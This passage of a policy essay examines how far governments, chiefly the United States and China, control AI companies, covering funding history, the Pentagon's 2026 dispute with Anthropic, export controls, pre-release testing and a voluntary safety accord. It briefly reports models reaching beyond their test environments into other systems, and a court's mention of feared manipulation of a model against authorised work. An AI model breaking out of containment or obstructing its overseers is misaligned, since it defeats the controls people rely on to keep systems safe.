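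| 2017–2021 | Little new collective alarm | Project Maven; a national commission that asked for $40 billion |
| 2023 | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading laboratories warned of extinction | US reporting rules, the Bletchley summit and testing institutes |
| 2024 | Over a third of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% risk of an outcome as bad as extinction | Voluntary testing agreements with companies |

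The last survey in the table is the largest, with 2,778 researchers questioned by AI Impacts and its partners in late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. This was a change from the small, self-selected groups of a decade earlier, though the worry was not entirely new. In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed 355 machine-learning researchers, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts acknowledges in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that nearly four times as many people did not reply.

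By 2023, concern was common, but governments had not taken over AI development. This counts against the premise that alarm among scientists leads to a takeover, but less than it first appears, because Bostrom wrote of scientists who thought superintelligence might be just around the corner. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. An official who believed them could expect to have more than twenty years to manage a grave problem.

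### What states paid for instead

Governments funded AI research while companies pulled ahead. In 2015 the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research, roughly ten times the yearly average of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, before adjusting for inflation. The money was spread across many agencies and purposes, none of which was building AGI.

The most ambitious relevant project was the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose as one of its flagships in 2013, with a proposed budget of around €1 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be software copies of brains, so this was the nearest any government came to funding that approach. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project,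 complaining that the simulation was premature and the management opaque. Mediators largely agreed with them. New managers replaced Markram's small executive group and shifted the work to brain maps, databases and shared computing tools.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, two thirds of it from the EU. It left a detailed atlas of the human brain and a research platform that scientists still use, but no simulated brain. Its budget of about €60 million a year was also small, given that DeepMind alone reportedly spent $160 million in 2016. Markram's project promised a distant scientific result on a fixed timetable, the same mistake that critics had found in Japan's Fifth Generation project.

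DARPA got better results with less money. From 2003 it spent about $150 million over five years on software assistants that could learn, most of it on CALO, a project at the research institute SRI. SRI turned part of the work into a start-up, Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. DARPA also ran races for self-driving vehicles. Nobody finished the first, in 2004, but a Stanford team won $2 million the next year, and its leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's self-driving car project. In 2009 DARPA invited proposals on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In 2018 it announced more than $2 billion for AI, spread over several years and dozens of programmes.

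DARPA repeatedly backed the right ideas early, and companies then took them up. That was its aim, so by its own standards it succeeded. To own the results, the government would have needed to keep Thrun and the Siri team, and nobody in Washington seems to have thought that was DARPA's purpose.

### Hogarth's forecast of 2018

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth argued that governments would soon stop leaving AI to companies. He listed nine things a state could do, ordered roughly from most to least common over the previous decade: funding research, setting standards, subsidising investors, investing directly, becoming a major customer, blocking foreign takeovers, blocking foreign investment, blocking foreign partnerships and nationalising companies. He expected the measures at the bottom of the list to become much more common within a few years.

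Hogarth was partly right by the end of 2024. Governments were funding and buying far more AI. Britain passed a law in 2021 that let ministers block takeovers in sensitive industries, including AI, and in 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. But no Western government had nationalised a leading AI company. Hogarth had asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google, but Britain never tried. He also predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it would want strong companies to compete with China's, but it sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

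He was about right on how much AI investment would grow, but wrong about who would pay for it. He cited an estimate that big technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, about ten times what states were spending. He thought states would be slow to start but unstoppable once they did, as the United States had been with the bomb, and that total investment could then grow 10 to 100 times. The four big American companies expected to spend $720–740 billion on equipment in 2026. That is not quite the same measure, but it is around thirty times the 2016 figure, which is within his range.

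In 2018 Hogarth asked readers to imagine Britain spending close to its annual defence budget of £45 billion on AI. In June 2023 the British government put him in charge of a new taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became Britain's AI testing institute that autumn.

### Why no programme began

The best explanation for why governments started no AGI programme before 2022 is that they did not believe AGI was near, which is the reason officials gave at the time. Both the White House and JASON wrote that it was too remote to matter much, and the professional bodies agreed. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that officials had compared the promise of AI with that of mobile computing. He guessed that they knew better but were trying not to alarm the public. This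 is possible, but JASON was even more dismissive in its advice to the Pentagon. The White House's follow-up report in December 2016 was about jobs.

MIRI's study holds up fairly well against this record. Officials in 2016 conceded that harmful superintelligence might someday be possible but decided that it should barely affect policy, much as officials before 2008 had set aside an unlikely financial disaster. The group they told to watch for milestones had members from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, who all shared responsibility for the problem, but it was no one's main job. The comparison fails in one respect, because Sinick was thinking of prominent people who dismissed an accurate warning about the financial system, whereas the White House asked the field for its opinion and got a reassuring answer.

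Disbelief is a weaker explanation for 2023 and 2024, when presidents and prime ministers were discussing catastrophe in public. Governments may still not have started a programme because AI improved gradually, with no event as sudden as the launch of Sputnik. The researchers whom the White House consulted in 2016 could not agree on what a warning would look like. Some suggested a robot that could do all the housework, some a single method that replaced many, and others a program that could apply what it learned in one field to another. JASON observed that every success shifted the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI.

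South Korea offers a rough test of this explanation. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go on live television, and the government responded partly to that defeat by promising $863 million for AI research over five years. In 2018 it added six institutes and a fund for AI chips, but it did not attempt a national AGI project. ChatGPT had a similar effect on a larger scale, and governments responded with rules, tests and summits. Gradual progress probably did more to delay governments' responses than to determine what form they took.

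Pay and clearance rules were an obstacle to recruiting for a national project. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and private laboratories could pay them several times a civil servant's salary. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) devotes a chapter to technical talent in government, and the commission proposed an academy to train it. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commission called neglect of the problem a national security risk. But a government that is worried enough can get round such rules. Britain's testing institute hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months of opening, and the Manhattan Project worked largely through contractors. Recruitment problems would have made a national project harder and slower, but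 there is little sign that they stopped anyone who wanted one.

Earlier failures also had some influence, mostly by making officials doubt forecasts. In 2016 the White House recalled the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and noted that it took forty. The White House did not hold the collapse of Strategic Computing against government research, and was proud of CALO and the self-driving races. In Britain the discouraging precedent was state ownership. Conservative members of parliament always answered Hogarth by bringing up British Leyland, the carmaker the government had rescued in the 1970s at great cost and without much success.

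Officials preferred to buy from companies, and this is the explanation that fits the whole period. In 2016 the White House expected private firms to be "the main engine of progress on AI". JASON wanted the Pentagon to know enough to be a "smart buyer", and warned that only large organisations with huge stores of data and graphics chips could do much of the leading research. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* reports that when Project Maven needed help, its managers invited over 300 people from industry and universities to a meeting in Maryland. Officials still preferred to buy from companies after they changed their minds about AGI in 2023, when disbelief could no longer explain the lack of a programme.

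Some of that advice came from interested parties. Defense One (2021) pointed out that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had people on the fifteen-member national commission. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that the commission had consulted widely, and that he had abstained on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. Corporate influence may have strengthened the preference but did not create it, since JASON, which drew mainly on university scientists, had given similar advice four years earlier.

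The best single test of whether the US government would commandeer AI came in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven and Google declined to renew the contract. A leading company's refusal to help the military in wartime gave the government a good excuse to step in, but the Pentagon accepted the decision and found other suppliers. The stakes were low, though, since software that labels drone video is a long way from AGI, and a government might behave very differently over something it thought could decide a war.

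The scientists who worried about AI seldom asked governments to speed up their own work, as physicists had in 1939. When the White House invited comments in 2016, Bostrom, who had predicted nationalisation two years earlier, suggested four topics for safety research, such as making sure that people can always interrupt a machine. The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk wanted governments to make the risk a priority but did not say how. In November 2024, a commission concerned with China did ask Congress for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, arguing that the United States might otherwise lose a race.

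## How far the United States government had moved by December 2026

By December 2026, two years after a commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, the United States still had no such programme, but its government had become much more involved in private companies' work. The Pentagon had agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks, federal officials were testing some models before release, and the government had bought nearly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. The Pentagon had also threatened to force one AI company to supply the military on the military's terms.

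Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that people can control a technology without building it, so it makes sense to rank these measures by how much control each can give, from weakest to strongest. A government can use several of them at once.

| Position | Legal instrument | Who decides | What a company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder and customer | Contracts and grants | The agency that pays | Any term, or the whole deal |
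| Gatekeeper | Export control law | The Commerce Department | Nothing, unless it gives up the sale |
| Tester and supervisor | Voluntary agreements; consumer protection law | The company, for tests; the Federal Trade Commission, for investigations | Tests and audits, but not a valid legal demand for evidence |
| Shareholder | A negotiated purchase of shares | The government and the company's board | The purchase, but not the rights that come with it afterwards |
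| Owner | An act of Congress, with compensation | Congress and the president, subject to the courts | Nothing, though it can sue over legality and price |

### Funder and customer

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute that grew out of this relationship. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements worth up to the same amount that summer. An agency chooses its supplier and proposes terms, and the company can refuse them.

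The sums are small for firms of this size. Spread evenly, Anthropic's maximum came to $25 million a quarter, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. Access matters more than money to both sides. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it the Top Secret clearance needed for classified work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), on a national security directive that President Trump signed in June 2026, says that the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. The military had already used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Carrigan's complaint that Bostrom had ignored the ties between technology firms and the security state looks much stronger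 now than in 2023.

The Genesis Mission sounds more like the project early forecasters had in mind. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform on which AI could test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

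But the Genesis Mission aims to speed up discovery in fields such as energy, materials and nuclear security, not to build AGI, and it relies on companies as partners instead of replacing them. Trump's order also provided no money, so the work depended on funding from Congress. In December 2025 the department announced its first investments, which totaled about $320 million, an amount that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend on equipment and buildings in under four hours.

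The Mission partly fills the gap that kept the Department of Energy from using its supercomputers to lead in AI. The department's laboratories now have orders to build AI models for science, on secure sites with cleared staff. If the government later wanted an AGI project, it could start with these laboratories, but it would still need the researchers and several hundred times the money.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

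In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of the model and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without human control.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write the lawful-use clause into every AI contract.

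Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday evening to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. President Biden had used the Act only to collect information from AI developers, but it also allows a president to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. Hegseth's use of the Act would have prevented Anthropic from refusing the Pentagon's orders.

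Specialists doubted that the Act could make a company drop limits of this kind, according to The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthopic ultimatum on guardrails*. Much would have depended on what the Pentagon ordered. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the military used the model. An order to deliver the same model without those terms would have been fairly close to an ordinary defence order. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hegseth was threatening to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs. That could have meant forcing Anthropic's researchers to train a new model, which is much closer to commandeering a laboratory.

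The administration chose the label instead. Amodei refused the terms on 26 February, and the next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that these measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon could do the company far more financial harm through its contractors than by withholding its own payments.

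Officials kept trying to work with Anthropic while they punished it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. The NSA and NASA began using it, according to press reports that the judge cited.

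Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also thought the February threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger. She stressed that the Pentagon could still buy from whomever it liked.

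The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September, when it upheld by two to one a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April the same court had refused to suspend the label while the case went on. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

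So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but under Lin's ruling it cannot bar those contractors from dealing with Anthropic on anything else. Both positions could change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

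The Pentagon's defenders have a reasonable concern about relying on a supplier that keeps a say over its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates in military operations. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the appeals court that the decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic is right about the consequences of refusing. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon simply replaced it. In 2026 Anthropic refused two uses and offered to help with the handover, yet faced exclusion from the whole defence market.

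The government did nearly the opposite of the takeover that Tomasik and Bostrom predicted. It had a law for compelling a supplier to hand over its product, but it chose to stop using the product. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon could do this because it had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. When several companies sell models of similar quality, the state has little need to seize any one of them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might compel a company to hand over its model if no other company had the one he wanted.

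### Gatekeeper

The government has stronger powers over chips than over models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods need a licence to leave the country, and since October 2022 it has required one for the most advanced AI chips bound for China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A chipmaker can lobby or sue, but if that fails it must give up the sale.

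Trump has relaxed some of these controls. In May 2025 his administration withdrew a rule from Biden's final days in office before companies had to comply with it. The rule would have limited chip sales to most of the world and required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who has them can run the model without its maker's help. The licence requirement was the closest the United States had come to treating the models themselves as controlled goods.

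Policy on selling chips to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for it case by case. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications. The government therefore takes its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, before they go on to China.

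Officials who believed that a lead of a few months in AI could decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let their main rival buy better chips in return for a quarter of the sale price. The officials who allowed the sales might reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. That is a normal argument in trade policy, but Shulman and Armstrong's hypothetical governments, racing towards an intelligence explosion, would not have accepted it.

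Export rules also give officials little say over OpenAI or Anthropic, which can buy chips in the United States without a licence. The government could largely control who trains the next model by rationing chips inside the country, and the Defense Production Act allows a president to allocate scarce materials. No administration has done this with AI chips.

### Testing before release

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its reporting rules, on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department kept the testing institute Biden's administration had set up, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

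Companies submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release whatever its testers find. Companies benefit by having their models checked by people who know more than they do about weapons and cyberattacks, and they get some political protection if something later goes wrong.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which officials can spend up to a month checking a leading AI model for dangers to national security before its developer releases it. Developers can decline to take part. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The order also set up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency work with willing companies to find and fix software flaws, according to CGTN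 (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

Trump's arrangement has less legal force than Biden's, but officials may learn more from it. Biden's order gave them only test results, whereas Trump's lets them study the model itself for weeks if the company agrees. This is close to what Altman proposed in 2015, except that officials cannot require companies to take part.

Outsiders have no good way to tell how well the process works. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework behind the order. They objected to the government getting priority access to frontier systems through a confidential process. Secrecy has some justification, since a public list of tests for dangerous abilities would help people who want to cheat on them or misuse the models. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company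 has declined a test or what officials did after a bad result.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. In response, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House lists under its owner, SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The Accord covers the models that companies are training and selling now. Its title is misleading for readers who know the term from Bostrom, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

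Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
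3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord's model is financial auditing, where a company keeps its own controls, an internal team checks them, and an outside firm then checks both. But financial auditors work to standards that the company did not write, and the law punishes companies for false accounts. Under the Accord, the companies are to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves, and a company that falls short faces no penalty.

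Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord's text leaves room for laws or regulations later.

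The companies set no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

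Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of his vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum against Anthropic nine months earlier. In 2026 the country's most senior intelligence official was openly meeting representatives of the leading AI projects and agreeing a timetable with them, whereas Bostrom had imagined intelligence agencies quietly monitoring such projects from outside. The group also discussed what the companies' AI had recently discovered about cryptography. The White House said afterwards that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. So officials are following the companies' results closely enough to have a view on them, which neither the White House nor JASON thought necessary a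 decade earlier.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The strongest supervision so far comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that can investigate any company for unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models.

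A company that objects to such a demand can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC can go to court to enforce the demand. Unlike CAISI's tests and the Accord, the investigation therefore does not depend on the company's consent.

The FTC has no authority to forbid a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous. But it can act against a company that misled its customers about safety, and its settlements can be severe. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete face-recognition models that the company had built from users' photos without proper consent. The ability to have a model deleted gives the FTC real power over developers, though Congress granted that power to protect consumers, not to manage an intelligence explosion.

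### Shareholder

In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had already promised the company for chip factories. Intel could legally have refused, but it badly needed the money, and two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive resign.

The stake in Intel gives the government little power. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything. It can buy another 5% cheaply, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. The government wanted to keep advanced chipmaking in the country, and the terms serve that purpose without giving it control of the company.

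A single share can give the government more control than owning a tenth of a company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, Trump obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over selling the company, moving its computers overseas or releasing a model. So far as is publicly known, the government holds neither a golden share nor ordinary stock in any company that trains leading models. If it wanted control over AI, it would probably prefer a veto to a large block of stock, because the stock would cost far more.

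### Owner

A president who wanted to own an AI company outright would almost certainly need Congress to authorize it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act had originally allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Courts give presidents much more freedom over what the government buys. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products, though she found the order unlawful as retaliation.

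The Constitution also requires the government to pay a fair price for what it takes. Basu reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A national project funded at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would receive about $130 billion a year, so buying OpenAI alone at that price would take almost eleven years of its budget. When Bostrom wrote about nationalisation in 2014, Google had just bought DeepMind for a few hundred million dollars, which a government could easily have matched.

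### Where the United States stands

In December 2026 the American government is a customer of the leading AI companies, a gatekeeper for the chips they use, and a tester of the models they agree to show it. Its supervision of these companies is mostly voluntary, with the FTC as the main exception. It owns shares in a chipmaker but, as far as is publicly known, not in any AI developer, and it owns no AI developer outright. Its role is therefore between gatekeeper and supervisor, far short of the national project that Brockman tentatively planned for OpenAI in 2017 without setting a date.

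The government's involvement in AI has risen and fallen. Its reporting rules were stricter in 2024 than they are now, and its limits on chips for China were stricter in early 2025 than in January 2026. The June order and the Accord increased its involvement, and both came after Anthropic had shown officials what Mythos could do. Officials do seem to respond to alarming capabilities, as the takeover forecast assumed, but so far they have invited companies to cooperate rather than taking them over.

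The first sign of a move up the scale would be a company losing its right to refuse the government. The clearest example would be a law or order that made testing before release compulsory, especially if officials could delay a model that failed. A Defense Production Act order for a model would be just as significant, even if the company kept its shareholders and other customers. So would a golden share in a frontier developer, or a request to Congress for tens of billions of dollars to train models at the national laboratories. Larger Pentagon contracts would mean much less, because companies could still turn them down.

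The Accord's January deadline will be an early test of the government's role. If a company misses it and faces no consequences, the arrangement will be self-regulation in the sense Trump described. If the White House responds to a missed deadline by asking Congress to write the four layers of control into law, the government will have become a full supervisor.

Some of the strongest measures might not be visible to the public. The government could classify research, as it did with the SILEX process for enriching uranium, or require security clearances for the people who train the largest models. Outsiders might notice only that researchers had stopped publishing, foreign staff had left, or a company had stopped describing its newest system.

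## China and other states

China's best AI models, like America's, come from companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI is a start-up in Beijing, and Alibaba made its money from online shopping. This suggests that companies can lead in AI even under a government that directs the economy much more firmly than the United States does. China's government owns the country's biggest banks, publishes five-year plans and can order a private firm to cancel a sale to a foreigner.

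### Plans and public money

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which Musk warned his OpenAI colleagues about that month. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030, according to *China's Advanced AI Research*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In August 2025 the State Council added the "AI Plus" initiative, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that both programmes mainly aim to apply AI in manufacturing, medicine, science, education and government services.

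The public money is considerable, but Beijing spreads it widely. Chan cites a new national venture capital fund of $138 billion, with robotics among its main targets. The total includes money Beijing hopes to attract from local governments and private investors over about twenty years, so it comes to roughly $7 billion a year. A separate national fund for AI companies started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. In March 2025 investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all put money into Zhipu, so city governments own part of one of China's leading model developers.

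Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, and its yearly average is about a twelfth of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. China is therefore a better place than the United States to test Altman's remark that a serious government would out-resource any company. If Beijing gave an AGI project 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, that would be around $80 billion a year, more than four times Alibaba's yearly average. Beijing has not tried to outspend its own companies, though it easily could.

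The Chinese state has built some AI systems of its own. In December 2025, a month after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, China launched a system that uses the national supercomputing network to carry out scientific research with little human direction, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). Like the Genesis Mission, the system is meant to speed up science.

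### A Manhattan Project for chip machines

The Chinese government runs a project much like the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to build chipmaking machines rather than AGI. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, at around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to China.

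Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype chipmaking machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering and finished it in early 2025. Recruits had to use identity cards in false names at work, and the project kept its teams apart so that few people knew its full extent. The government runs the project, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at firms and state institutes. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the machine produced the light it needs but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

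Chan traces the urgency to American policy. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese firms had 41% of it in 2025. Chinese factories still have to make advanced chips on older machines, which produce more defective chips and raise the cost of each one. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past the foreign controls.

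So the Chinese state is willing to run a secret crash programme when a foreign government prevents private firms from buying what they need. That was true of chips but not of AI models, because Chinese companies were already making good ones, and this is probably the main reason Beijing has left model development to them. The lithography project is also easier for a state, because ASML has already shown that the machine works and the government is the obvious customer for a machine that nobody will sell to China.

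### Control without ownership

Beijing has more ways than Washington to control a company it does not own. Since 2023, firms have had to register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and their answers must uphold "core socialist values". State bodies have also bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. These stakes work like the golden share that Trump obtained in US Steel.

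In 2026 Beijing extended its control to individual researchers. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (ThePrint, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to travel abroad. The government had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms. It now decides whom to restrict by how important it thinks they are to the country, whoever employs them. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which relays a second Bloomberg report, adds that in September the authorities told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children would need permission too, even for short trips.

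The evidence for these limits is good but incomplete. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and neither report could establish how many researchers the rules cover or whether they apply to every family. The published rules are narrower. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026) reports that from 15 September 2026, officials can stop a citizen from leaving who has broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) describes another set of rules, in force since July, that restricts sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports.

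This control can reach companies that have left China. Manus, a maker of AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. While investigating the deal, it had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China, according to the Financial Times. Tomasik had suspected that other countries would stop developers from escaping to a safe haven. Here the home country did so by restricting people who were still in China, without taking over the company. Manus did not train frontier models, so Beijing would presumably try at least as hard to keep DeepSeek.

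In September, Gizmodo reported that China's internet regulator was checking whether two leading laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had passed their users' queries to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

If Bloomberg's sources are right, China keeps a list of its most important AI researchers and restricts their movements, which is closer to the surveillance Bostrom expected than anything Washington is known to have done. But the researchers still work for private firms, which decide what to train and sell the results. The restrictions could also weaken the industry they are meant to protect, since ambitious engineers may now prefer to leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

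### Whether China has a national AGI project

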